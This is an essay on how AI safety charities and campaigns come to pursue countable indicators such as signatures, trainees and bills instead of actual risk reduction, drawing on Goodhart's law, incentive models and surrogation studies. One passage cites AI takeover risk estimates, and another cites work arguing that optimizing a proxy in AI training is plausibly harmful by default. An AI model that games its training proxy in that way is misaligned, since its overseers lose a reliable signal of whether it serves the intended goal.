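# When AI safety organizations pursue measurable milestones instead of risk reduction

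## Why AI safety organizations rely on indicators short of risk reduction

AI safety organizations are charities, research groups and policy bodies that try to make a catastrophe caused by advanced AI less likely or less severe. They train researchers, ask companies and politicians to sign commitments, draft laws, and press governments to found testing institutes. Their goal is risk reduction, which is the amount by which their work lowers the probability or severity of such a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that amount, so the organizations use indicators to guide their work and report progress. Indicators are countable things that they take as signs of progress towards the goal. According to Goodhart's law, an indicator tends to stop tracking its goal once people pursue it for its own sake.

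ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), is a fairly typical case. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* states that the group's purpose is to avert the extinction risk from such systems. It then reports that, in little more than a year, the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians, formed a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers, sparked two debates in the House of Lords and prompted hearings in the Canadian Parliament. A version posted in March, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), raised the tally to 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 parliamentarians had signed the group's statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

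None of these figures measures extinction risk, and nobody could supply one that does. Signatories to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise of binding regulation. They hold this opinion publicly, but it doesn't oblige them to vote for anything. The outreach analysis compares ControlAI with other UK campaigns that sought endorsements from individual parliamentarians, and it looks only at sign-ups. It can show whether 125 signatures is a lot, but not whether anyone is safer.

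### Why feedback on the real goal is missing

The catastrophe that AI safety organizations are trying to prevent has never happened, so there is no past rate to compare with a present one. Years without a catastrophe also provide almost no evidence about whether an organization's work reduced the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk is 1% and that an organization's work, if it succeeds, cuts this to 0.9%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then about 91.4% if the work succeeded and 90.4% if it did nothing. Someone who began the decade thinking the two cases equally likely should end it about 50.3% confident that the work succeeded. Cutting the world's risk by a tenth would be a remarkable achievement for one charity, and smaller effects would be even harder to detect.

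Effects also come late. A student who finishes a training course this year may do their most useful work a decade from now. A law passed today may matter only when a regulator first uses it against a system that nobody has built yet. Grant decisions, board meetings and annual reports come much sooner.

It is also hard to separate one organization's effect on risk from everyone else's. If an AI company delays a dangerous release, the cause might be a regulator, a journalist, a worried employee, a rival's accident or any of a dozen campaigns. To credit one organization, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without its work. High Pay Centre's *Kittens are evil*, an article on the faults of target-setting in public services, relays what the researcher Toby Lowe calls social policy's "uncertainty principle", which holds that the more one knows about an outcome, the more complex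 it becomes, and the less one can attribute it to a particular cause. ControlAI makes a causal claim of this kind when it says it sparked two Lords debates. Attributing a safer world to one organization would be harder, because that outcome is far more complex than a debate.

Some people do estimate the risk itself. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does today, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since revised the reduction downwards. Such estimates may well help someone choose a strategy, but they are one person's judgement, and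 events within a grant period are unlikely to confirm or refute them. They also compare whole scenarios, so they can't be used to work out how far 125 signatures move the world from the first scenario towards the second.

### The chain from activity to lower risk

A theory of change connects the signatures to the goal. It is an organization's account of the steps by which its work is supposed to lead there. For a campaign like ControlAI's, the steps are roughly as follows. Staff write to lawmakers and meet them (activity). Some lawmakers are briefed (output). Some of them sign a statement, or one of them introduces a bill (a milestone, which is a single event that serves as an indicator). A government then makes rules, and companies build or release their systems differently (changed behaviour). If the rules are the right ones, catastrophe becomes less likely (lower risk).

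Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drawn up. It was a private members' bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. Getting it introduced was arguably a more demanding milestone than collecting the signatures, but neither requires any company to do anything differently.

The four things AI safety organizations most often count all come before the last two steps. The bottom row refers to AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

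| What organizations count | Place on the chain | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | Output | Graduates do useful work that nobody else would have done, and developers or governments act on it |
| Commitments signed | Milestone | Signatories do something they would not have done anyway |
| Bills introduced | Milestone | A legislature passes the bill, a regulator enforces it, and developers change what they do |
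| AI safety institutes founded | Milestone | The institute gets access to models, finds real dangers, and somebody with power responds |

An institute is an unusual entry because it is itself an organization. From the day it opens, it has its own chain of activities and outputs.

The expected risk reduction from collecting signatures is roughly N × p × q × r, where N is the number of signatures, p is the chance that a signature changes what a lawmaker does, q is the chance that such a change leads to a rule that companies obey, and r is the amount by which the rule lowers risk. (This simplifies how legislatures work, since a law needs a majority and the last vote counts for more than the first.) The organization can count N but has to guess p, q and r. Doubling the signatures doubles the risk reduction only if those three stay the same, and the staff's work to raise N can change them.

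*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general problem with two functions. G(s) is the value of a state of the world s by the true goal, and M(s) is its value on the indicator. A decision-maker who lacks the knowledge to act on G acts on M instead, for example by accepting only states where M(s) reaches some threshold c. The result then depends on whether M and G still rise and fall together among the accepted states, and the paper distinguishes four ways in which they may not.

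### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on a study that found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control money growth if the relationship held. New rules followed in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 the broad measure of money, £M3, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, while the narrower measure, M1, behaved much as before. Goodhart (1997), in the memoir *Whither Now?*, attributed much of this to the new rules themselves, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. Other countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the measure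 that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned the observation into a joke for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference and published the papers in 1976, identifies "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the paper with the first reference to the law. In its usual form, the law is that a regularity found in past statistics will "tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control, and Goodhart (2006) repeated that wording in an article on the euro area. In the memoir's blunter version, the regularity "will collapse". The softer wording is better because the law describes a tendency and should not be treated as a theorem. Goodhart's own short account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited empirical observation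 and no deeper analysis.

The Conservative government that took office in Britain in 1979 made a target for £M3 central to its strategy against inflation, although the Bank, including Goodhart, had warned that the relationship was too unreliable for this. In the summer of 1980, as the government removed a control on bank deposits, £M3 rose by nearly 5% in one month, more than double the Bank's forecast, and it kept growing fast. The government missed its target badly, but inflation still fell at about the rate it had wanted, which is the less familiar way for an indicator to lose its meaning.

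The American psychologist Donald Campbell had drawn a similar conclusion about social statistics, and Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks that Campbell probably reached it first. In the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant reproduce, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence concerns a statistical relationship that stops holding; Campbell adds that the work itself can get worse. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one anecdote, people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions surrounded the vote count and hardly any surrounded the census. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody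 had used the census for much.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, rather than either of them, wrote the sentence that most people now quote: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart’s Law*, Parker's entry in a glossary of open scholarship, cites it to page 308 of *‘Improving ratings’*, Strathern's 1997 article on the audit of British universities. Strathern had examinations in mind. Once everyone expects students to get an upper-second degree, the grade is less useful for judging any one student.

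The essay *goodhart's law, slight return* argues that the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, cannot be right as it stands. Its example is a vaccination programme that aims to cut smallpox cases, which does not make the number of cases a worse measure of smallpox. The essay also points out that Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed all targets. On this reading, the law covers intermediate measures, the ones that stand in for something else. A reader replied that nobody can count smallpox cases either, only detected or reported ones, and that a programme could lower those by testing less. The reply seems fair, but the dispute hardly matters for AI safety, because every count in the table above is an intermediate measure on either view.

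### Evidence, management aid or target

People can use the same number for different purposes. An outsider may treat the 125 signatures as evidence of whether ControlAI's campaign is making progress, preferably alongside what similar campaigns achieved. ControlAI's staff may use the figure to decide how to spend their time. If meetings produce signatures and letters do not, they can stop writing letters. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* quotes a phrase that fits this second use, that most indicators of healthcare performance are "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they prompt someone to investigate but don't measure performance.

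An indicator becomes a target when people are rewarded for raising it or set out to raise it. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should. A number appears in one annual report because it is true and encouraging, and a year later somebody asks why it has not grown. Goodharting means raising an indicator in ways that don't serve its goal, or that harm that goal, whether or not anyone intends this. The health service article also describes a target meant to improve access to family doctors; in a survey, 30% of patients said their practice would not let them book three or more working days ahead.

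Organizations often have to show results to a funder. Sport NZ's *The trouble with performance measures* observes that public bodies are ostensibly accountable to the public but in practice answer to regulators, government departments and funders, and that they choose indicators because the data are easy to collect. A charity's board that meets a few times a year also needs something short to look at. For staff, "organized 40 briefings" is easier to put on a CV than a small and unknowable change in extinction risk. Totals also affect an organization's reputation, since journalists, donors and rival groups can compare them. ControlAI's report follows its counts directly with plans for a larger US operation and a presence in every G7 country, as any growing organization's report might.

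Funders are not entirely neutral checks on the organizations they support. Goodhart notes in his short account that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may be reluctant to intervene when they see others manipulating the result. A foundation that has backed a training programme for three years likewise has its own reasons to welcome a rising number of graduates. This can happen without anyone being cynical, since a campaigner who sincerely believes that signatures lead to laws will pursue signatures.

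Without indicators, a project that does nothing for its goal looks to its staff much like one that works, because in both cases people are busy, meetings go well, and no catastrophe occurs. Manheim still considers abandoning measurement a reasonable option when the harm from distorted incentives would outweigh the benefit from improved ones.

Indicators reveal some of these failures, but poor results are more informative than good ones. Suppose ControlAI's 200 briefings had produced three signatures. Signing is an early and easy step, and a lawmaker who will not sign a statement is unlikely to fight for a law, so the staff would have learned within months that the message or the method was wrong. A high count supports a much weaker conclusion, because every later step can still fail. The same holds for checks on other early steps. A team that screens sewage for new viruses can test whether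 its method finds the known ones, and a course that trains researchers can test whether its students can carry out a piece of research at the end. If they cannot, the organizers know, without estimating extinction risk, that the course has to change.

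## How pursuing an indicator weakens its link to the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which an indicator can come apart from its goal into four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together:

- Regressional: people who select for a high indicator also select for the error in it.
- Extremal: very high values of the indicator arise in circumstances unlike those in which people saw it rise and fall with the goal.
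- Causal: the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the connection between the indicator and the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody else, who has different goals, breaks the connection.

Their illustrations are mostly wind speeds, school tests and cobras, but each variant has plausible counterparts in AI safety work.

### Choosing by a noisy score

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional variant as M = G + noise, with G again standing for true value and M for the score on the indicator. Suppose a foundation receives 100 applications from AI safety projects and can fund only one. G is the risk reduction that a project would bring about. The foundation can't observe it, so it scores each project on its staff, past publications and so on. Let G and the noise be independent of each other, and let both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard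 deviation of 1. (A project with G = 0 is then average, which need not mean worthless.)

The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, so the winning project will score about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Because G and the noise have the same variance, noise accounts on average for half of that score, and the winner's expected true value is only about 1.8.

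Nobody cheated and the scoring was unbiased, but a foundation that takes the winning project's score of 3.5 at face value, for example in a report to its board, will overestimate the project's value by a factor of two. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact indicator. It is also the mildest. The foundation could expect a value of 0 if it picked a project at random and about 2.5 if it had perfect knowledge. Choosing by the noisy score gives it an expected value of 1.8, roughly 70% of the possible gain, so it still made the best choice available to it.

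The foundation can make the wrong choice if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for established research groups and 2 for new campaigns. The foundation should then treat 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of a research group's lead as real, but only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of a campaign's. A research group that scores 3 has an expected value of 2.4, while a campaign that scores 5 has an expected value of 1, yet the campaign ranks first by raw score. Ranking by raw score tends to put the least accurately measured candidates at the top.

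A score also becomes less useful the more the foundation has already relied on it. In the original example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all projects, but about 0.38 among the top tenth by score and 0.30 among the top hundredth. After using the score to draw up a shortlist, the foundation should expect little help from it in ranking those projects.

### Errors with heavy tails

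With 10,000 applications instead of 100, the winner would score about 5.4 and have an expected value of about 2.7. Stricter selection widens the gap between score and value, but it still raises the winner's expected value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examine when this holds. They use the same equation, M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error, and work out what happens to G among cases where M exceeds a threshold m, as m increases without limit.

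They distinguish four outcomes as the bar for the score rises. Under "no Goodhart", the score stays correlated with the goal, G, above the bar, and the expected value of G climbs to its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation shrinks to zero, but the expected value of G still climbs to its maximum. In the weak case, the expected value of G stays below some ceiling short of the maximum, however high the bar. In the strong case, the expected value of G falls to its minimum, so selecting for the score does harm.

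The outcome depends on how often the goal and the error take extreme values. A quantity has a light tail if extreme values are rare enough to ignore, as with people's heights, and a heavy tail if a few values are far larger than the rest, as with wealth or online video views.

| True value (G) | Error (ξ) | Relation between them | Outcome as the bar rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail | Light tail | Independent | No Goodhart: selection keeps working |
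| Light tail | Light tail | Independent, or jointly normal with G varying more than the error | Benign: the correlation vanishes, but true value still rises |
| Heavy tail | Heavy tail | Independent | Depends on the relative shape of the two tails |
| Light tail | Heavy tail | Independent | Weak: true value stays below a ceiling, and a heavier tail makes this worse |
| Light tail | Heavy tail | Large errors go with low true value, in one constructed example | Strong: true value falls to its minimum |

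The results for cases where the goal and the error are independent come from earlier papers, including one by El-Mhamdi and Hoang. Majka and El-Mhamdi add the cases where the two are related.

As an example of the weak case, suppose the foundation funds educational videos about AI risk and ranks them by views. The videos differ moderately in how much good they do, but occasionally one goes viral because of a joke or a celebrity. A video with a thousand times the usual views almost certainly got them through this kind of luck, so the foundation can conclude very little from them about how useful the video is.

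For the strong case, Majka and El-Mhamdi let the true value follow an exponential distribution, in which high values quickly become rare, and made the error largest where the true value is close to zero. Above a high bar m, the expected true value is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b describes the error's tail (a larger b means a lighter tail). If b is 3, a bar ten times as high cuts the expected value to a hundredth. A lighter tail makes the fall steeper here, which is the reverse of the independent case, so the results don't support a general rule that heavy tails are bad. An AI safety counterpart might be a field in which the least substantial projects have the most time for publicity.

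Pursuing an indicator can do harm even when G and ξ are jointly normal, if the error tends to fall as G rises. The expected value of G when the score is above a high bar m is about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of G, b is now the variance of the error, and c is their covariance (a measure of how far they move together). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, which keeps this positive. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so G is a quarter of a point lower on average for each extra point on the score. Such an indicator was bad from the start. In most fields somebody would notice and drop it, but a foundation that never observes G could keep using it for years.

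These results concern selection from a fixed population as the bar rises without limit, and a foundation choosing one project from 100 is nowhere near that limit. They also assume that nobody reacts to being scored. To apply them, a foundation would need to know the tails of two quantities that, as Majka and El-Mhamdi say, nobody can observe in real settings. If a few projects account for most risk reduction, as seems plausible, the true value has a heavy tail, and a foundation whose errors are modest can select quite strictly without trouble.

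Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about a related problem, the training of general-purpose AI systems. They argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimization becomes harmful, and that the strong case is plausibly the default. The first claim seems to apply to organizations too, since a campaign can't tell from its signature count when more signatures will stop helping. The second is harder to accept for organizations, because Majka and El-Mhamdi reach the strong outcome in an example they constructed, and a charity with eight staff exerts much less pressure on its indicator than a training algorithm does.

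### Leaving the familiar range

Manheim and Garrabrant give two sources of the extremal variant. One is a model that fits the cases people have seen but is too simple. Suppose a campaign has briefed some lawmakers once and others twice, and the true value of n briefings to one lawmaker is n − 0.1n². One briefing is worth 0.9 and two are worth 1.6. A straight line through those two points predicts 7.2 for ten briefings, but the true value is 0 because the lawmaker has by then tired of the campaign. The best number is five, worth 2.5, which nobody could work out from the first two points.

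The other source is a change of regime, where the relationship was correct within the range people observed but a different one holds beyond some boundary. Imagine a research training programme that takes 20 students a year and has 20 experienced supervisors. Its graduates do well, so the number of graduates looks like a fair indicator of useful research. The programme then grows to 200 students but still has only 20 supervisors. Most of the new graduates have had a very different training from the earlier ones, and the organizers have no evidence about its effects.

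Regressional error makes a foundation too optimistic about the programme that scores best, and collecting more data of the same kind helps correct this. But more data on classes of 20 would not show what happens in a class of 200. Organizations can easily face this second problem, because funders usually reward a good small programme with money to expand it.

### Acting on the indicator

A foundation that only chooses among projects can make regressional and extremal errors, but causal errors require someone to intervene. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest illustration is a developer who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The windmills make the model fail, even if the developer understood everything correctly.

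Manheim and Garrabrant separate three kinds of intervention, which differ considerably in how much damage they do. In one, the decision-maker acts on a shared cause of the indicator and the goal. A lawmaker's concern about AI, for instance, might lead to both a signature and a later vote for regulation. If a campaign makes every lawmaker highly concerned, signatures and votes both rise, but signatures become less useful for predicting how each lawmaker will vote, because the remaining differences between lawmakers have other causes.

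Intervening on a step between the goal and the indicator is less productive. Suppose a training programme aims to produce competent researchers, competence leads to good final projects, and good projects earn high marks from outside reviewers. If staff polish the projects before the reviewers see them, the marks go up but the students are no more competent. The decision-maker can also change the indicator alone, for example by starting to count everyone who attended one session as "trained".

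Campaigns for signed commitments can combine these effects. In an invented example, a campaign asks ten AI companies to promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Each company has a 0.8 probability of signing. A company that signs has a 0.5 probability of implementing the promise, an implemented promise has a 0.5 probability of amounting to effective practice, and effective practice has a 0.4 probability of affecting risk.

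| Step | Strict wording | Vaguer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Company signs | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Signatory implements the promise | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Implementation is effective practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effective practice affects risk | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Two companies object to the wording, so the campaign replaces "before every release" with "where appropriate". All ten now sign, but the probability that each company implements the commitment falls to 0.3. The expected number of companies that implement it therefore falls by a quarter, even though the number of signatories rises by a quarter.

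The product falls because the vaguer text releases some of the original signatories from something they would otherwise have done. Under the strict wording, eight companies sign and, on average, four implement. If those eight had carried on as before and the two reluctant newcomers had done nothing, four of the ten signatories would still have implemented, and the product would have stayed at 0.08. Only three do under the vaguer text, so the newcomers can't account for the fall.

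There is still a reasonable case for the vaguer text. If every company signs, none has to fear a rival that stayed out, which might make all of them more willing to carry out the promise. In the example, the change would be a net gain as long as the probability of implementation stayed above 0.4. A campaign that counts only signatures will not find out whether it does, because that depends on how companies behave after signing.

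### When other people have their own goals

In the adversarial variant, the decision-maker faces someone who knows about the indicator and has a different goal. That person need not be dishonest. An AI company may sincerely believe that its products are safe and that regulation would do harm, and still prefer the commitments that burden it least.

Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model in which this happens without any reward for a high score. Suppose a government scores a company's possible safety plans by M = G + X, where G is a plan's real value for safety and X is something irrelevant, such as its length. The company knows this and chooses which plans to put forward by the product of X and its own benefit from the plan, so it favours long plans that suit it well. (Short plans that suit it badly also get a high product, since both factors are negative, but the government rejects those.)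 Length may be unrelated to the company's interests across all conceivable plans, but the two are correlated among the plans that both the company and the government select, so by preferring high scores the government partly prefers what the company wants.

Rewarding an indicator can weaken its link to the goal in further ways, which Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects. The name comes from a story, which they describe only as supposed, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their model, the reward gives the people being rewarded a new goal, raising the indicator, alongside the goals they already had. They then look for a cause of the indicator that nobody had considered because it had never varied.

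Suppose a foundation pays a training programme for each graduate. Courses have always lasted twelve weeks, so the agreement doesn't mention length. If the organizers switch to four-week courses, they can run three in the same time. They may well believe that a little training for many people is better than a lot for a few, and they might be right, but the foundation could no longer compare this year's graduates with last year's.

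The organizers could also leave the course alone and change whom they admit. If the foundation rewards publications by graduates, a programme can raise the figure by taking only applicants who already publish, even if it adds nothing to their work. Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as a separate kind of cobra effect because the organizers use selection and don't alter any cause.

### Effort moves towards what is counted

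Counting can do damage even if the count is accurate and nobody manipulates it. The standard explanation is the multitask model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. A worker divides time and attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. When the employer pays more for the measured tasks, each hour on an unmeasured task costs the worker more in lost pay, so the worker spends fewer hours on it.

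A hypothetical organizer has 40 hours a week to divide between recruiting students for a course and supervising their research. Recruits learn little without supervision, and without recruits there is no one to supervise, so the value of the week's work can be modeled as the hours of recruiting multiplied by the hours of supervision. On a flat salary, the organizer splits the week evenly, for a value of 20 × 20 = 400. When the employer introduces a bonus for each recruit, the organizer moves to 30 hours of recruiting and 10 of supervision. Recruitment rises by half, but the value falls to 300. The bonus may also persuade the organizer to work longer, but with 10 hours of supervision, getting back to 400 would take 40 hours of recruiting, for a 50-hour week.

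Holmström and Milgrom concluded from this that an employer may do best to pay a flat wage even for a task it can measure perfectly, because any bonus would pull effort away from the worker's other tasks. Their argument assumes the worker will do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay. If people would supervise students only for extra pay, a flat wage would not get the students supervised either. People who join an AI safety charity presumably care about its goal, so the assumption probably holds for most of them, and the case for weak incentives is stronger there than in telephone sales.

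*Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) describes the evidence as mixed on the model's prediction that real workers neglect the unrewarded parts of a job. The reward in the model also doesn't have to be money. Praise at a staff meeting, a line in the annual report or a renewed grant could shift the organizer's hours in the same way.

### Taking the count for the goal

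The worker in the multitask model knows that recruitment is only part of the job, but neglects the rest because it doesn't pay. Accounting researchers have studied a different possibility, which they call surrogation, in which people lose sight of the distinction. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) defines surrogation as acting as though a measure were the thing it represents. For example, a manager whose firm wants happy customers and tracks this with a survey comes to think that the aim is a high score.

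Choi, Hecht and Tayler ran two experiments in which they varied how managers' pay depended on measures of a strategy. They predicted that surrogation would be most common when pay depended on a single measure and less common when it depended on several. The results of both experiments supported this prediction. Their explanation draws on a proposal by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing.

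In a later experiment, described in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers each to play the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. A consultant had proposed nine numbered options for cutting costs by changing the chemicals. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but they differed in how much money they saved and how many microorganisms they left in the water. Half the participants received a fixed sum in an experimental currency, worth $5, and the other half received 20% of whatever the plant saved. Akinyele treated a higher-numbered choice as a sign of more surrogation. The average choice was 4.56 on fixed pay and 6.98 on performance pay, a gap of about one standard deviation.

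Akinyele also told half of each group that the city council was rigid and cared only about savings within the permitted range, and told the other half that it was flexible and would consider the consultant's warnings. Participants noticed the difference, since they rated the two councils very differently on rigidity. But it didn't significantly affect their choices, which averaged 6.03 under the rigid council and 5.58 under the flexible one.

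The gap between the pay schemes is large, but it is weak evidence of surrogation. Participants on performance pay earned more by choosing larger savings, so someone who understood what clean water was for but wanted the money would have made the same choice, as the multitask model predicts. The participants on fixed pay are more interesting because they gained nothing from savings but still chose, on average, around the middle of the range. Perhaps they had begun to treat savings as the goal, but the scenario had also told them that reducing costs was their job.

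To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep pay fixed and vary only whether people see a measure. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019), an article that Tayler co-wrote for managers, says that the presence of a measure produces some surrogation even when no pay is attached to it. It mentions studies that used brain scans and video games but doesn't give their figures. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions that respond more to concrete than to abstract words also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This fits the idea that measures are easier to grasp, but it doesn't show that anyone mistook them for the strategy.

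The article's main example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked them by the number of products each customer held. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The article reports that the employees under investigation blamed pressure more often than incentives, and that the bank had sales quotas as well as bonuses. Employees who opened accounts in secret surely still knew what a good customer relationship was. Surrogation seems more likely among the senior managers, who kept treating the total as good news.

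AI safety organizations look quite vulnerable to substituting a measure for their objective, if the psychology is right. Following Kahneman and Frederick, the article lists three conditions for this: the objective is abstract, the measure is concrete and conspicuous, and the person accepts the substitution, at least subconsciously. "A lower probability of catastrophe" is a very abstract objective, and nothing in an ordinary working day brings it to mind. The number of signatures is concrete and may be displayed on a chart in the office.

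Founders may be less likely than the people they hire to mistake an indicator for the goal. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers who chose the strategy themselves were less prone to this mistake, known as surrogation, but that deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no detectable effect. The people who start a campaign usually choose its theory of change and remember why they settled on signatures. Someone who joins in the fourth year may inherit the signature count without knowing the reasons for it. If this is right, staff turnover could shift an organization's focus from the goal to the indicator without anyone changing their mind.

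### Organizations that serve other organizations

Many AI safety organizations try to reduce risk indirectly, by recruiting, training, funding or advising people who will work for other organizations. Some of those organizations do the same for others. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, debated this arrangement early on. Hurford's *EA risks falling into a "meta trap"* (2015) accepted that a charity which moves several dollars to a good cause for each dollar it spends can do more good than a direct donation. But Hurford worried that a movement could become very good at expanding itself and less good at helping anyone.

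*Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"* (Shah, 2016) described the resulting chain of indicators. A team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, at the top of the chain, supported local groups and might count how many large groups there were. The local groups counted pledges to Giving What We Can, which asks people to promise part of their income to charity. Giving What We Can counted pledges and money. Some of the money went to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets and could look at its cost per net.

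Shah then imagined each of them Goodharting a little. The central team helps local groups count vaguely interested students as members. The groups attract people with free food and press them to sign the pledge, and many soon drop out. Giving What We Can builds a community for members who already earn, because they donate sooner, and the students lose interest before they have any income. The malaria charity hands out nets where distribution is cheap instead of where malaria is worst. If all this were true, Shah wrote, one would have to ask whether the central team was having much effect. Shah didn't believe this was true as described but found weaker versions credible, and suspected in particular that pledges from local groups were worth less than average.

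Each added link in such a chain weakens the correlation between the first indicator and the final goal. In the foundation's example, score and true value had a correlation of 0.71. With four such links in a row, each with its own independent error, the correlation falls to 0.71⁴, or about 0.25. Overestimates also compound. If each of four organizations overestimates its effect on the next by 25%, the first will overestimate its effect on the final goal by a factor of about 2.4. Shah points out that this inflates only claims about the end of the chain. An organization that reports only its effect on the next one adds just its own error.

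Shah also responds to this worry, arguing that an organization at the top usually supports many others and it would be odd if all of them failed. This holds if they would fail for separate reasons, but the argument is much weaker if they share a mistake, for example if a training programme's graduates all go into a line of research that turns out to be useless.

The benefit at the end of the malaria chain is much clearer than at the end of any chain in AI safety. Shah remains quite confident that the bednet charity does a lot of good, even if it chooses somewhat suboptimal places. However misleading the pledges and group sizes are, someone can still trace the money to the nets. A course that trains people to advise officials who might one day draft a rule for AI companies doesn't lead to a similarly well-established benefit.

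Organizations in a chain also tend to publish average returns. Giving What We Can claimed at the time to raise $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah observed that such organizations run many activities of varying quality, and that the next dollar normally goes to the least effective one. On the pessimistic assumptions, Shah would not have been surprised if the next dollar raised less than a dollar. The argument depends on the activities being independent and having diminishing returns. A young organization that is just getting big enough to work well could be an exception.

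Shared credit creates a different problem, which can arise even when every organization's figure is correct. In Shah's invented example, Alice hears about effective altruism from a local group, attends a workshop, starts a company after getting careers advice, and takes two separate giving pledges. Five organizations contributed, and each spent $1,000. Alice will do an additional $2,000 worth of good, none of which she would have done if any one of the five had been missing. Each organization can therefore truthfully report that it turned $1,000 into $2,000, even though together they spent $5,000 to produce that same $2,000 worth of good.

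The counterfactual is sound in each case, but it justifies the fifth organization's spending only if the other four have already spent their money. If all five had spent nothing, the world would have lost $2,000 of benefit and saved $5,000. A funder who supports all five and adds up their reports will find $10,000 of benefit, five times the real figure. Splitting the credit equally would give each organization $400 of benefit for the $1,000 it spent, and the funder would see that the arrangement loses money.

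Adding up counterfactual claims can also understate what a group of organizations achieved. If any one of the five would have been enough to set Alice on her path, none of them made a difference individually, and each would honestly report no impact. Yet there would have been no benefit without at least one of them. The total can therefore be too high if the organizations needed each other, or too low if they duplicated each other's work.

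The effect is simpler for counts of people, because several organizations can count the same person. A student might join a university AI safety group, take an online course, attend a summer fellowship, get careers advice and receive a small grant, and so appear in five annual reports. Anyone who adds up those reports to see how fast the field is growing will count five new researchers instead of one, and will probably miss the hours that established researchers spent interviewing, mentoring and writing references for that student.

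## Counting researchers trained and careers changed

A plain headcount counts a student who attended one seminar the same as one who later founded a research group. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, tried to fix this by weighting its count. *Our mistakes*, a public list of errors that the charity maintained until early 2023, explains in unusual detail how the weighting went wrong.

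### A weighted count of changed careers

80,000 Hours counted "plan changes", cases where its articles or coaching led someone to change their career plans. Staff rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to how much good they expected it to do, so one change rated 10 counted as much as a hundred rated 0.1. They called the total of these ratings "impact-adjusted significant plan changes".

The charity 80,000 Hours aimed to triple this total in 2017. It also meant to focus on career changes rated 10, but the two aims turned out to conflict. The rating scale didn't properly capture the value of the best changes. Those changes also took one to three years to come about, so work on them in 2017 would mostly count towards later totals. The projects the charity had listed for the year were better suited to producing changes rated 1.

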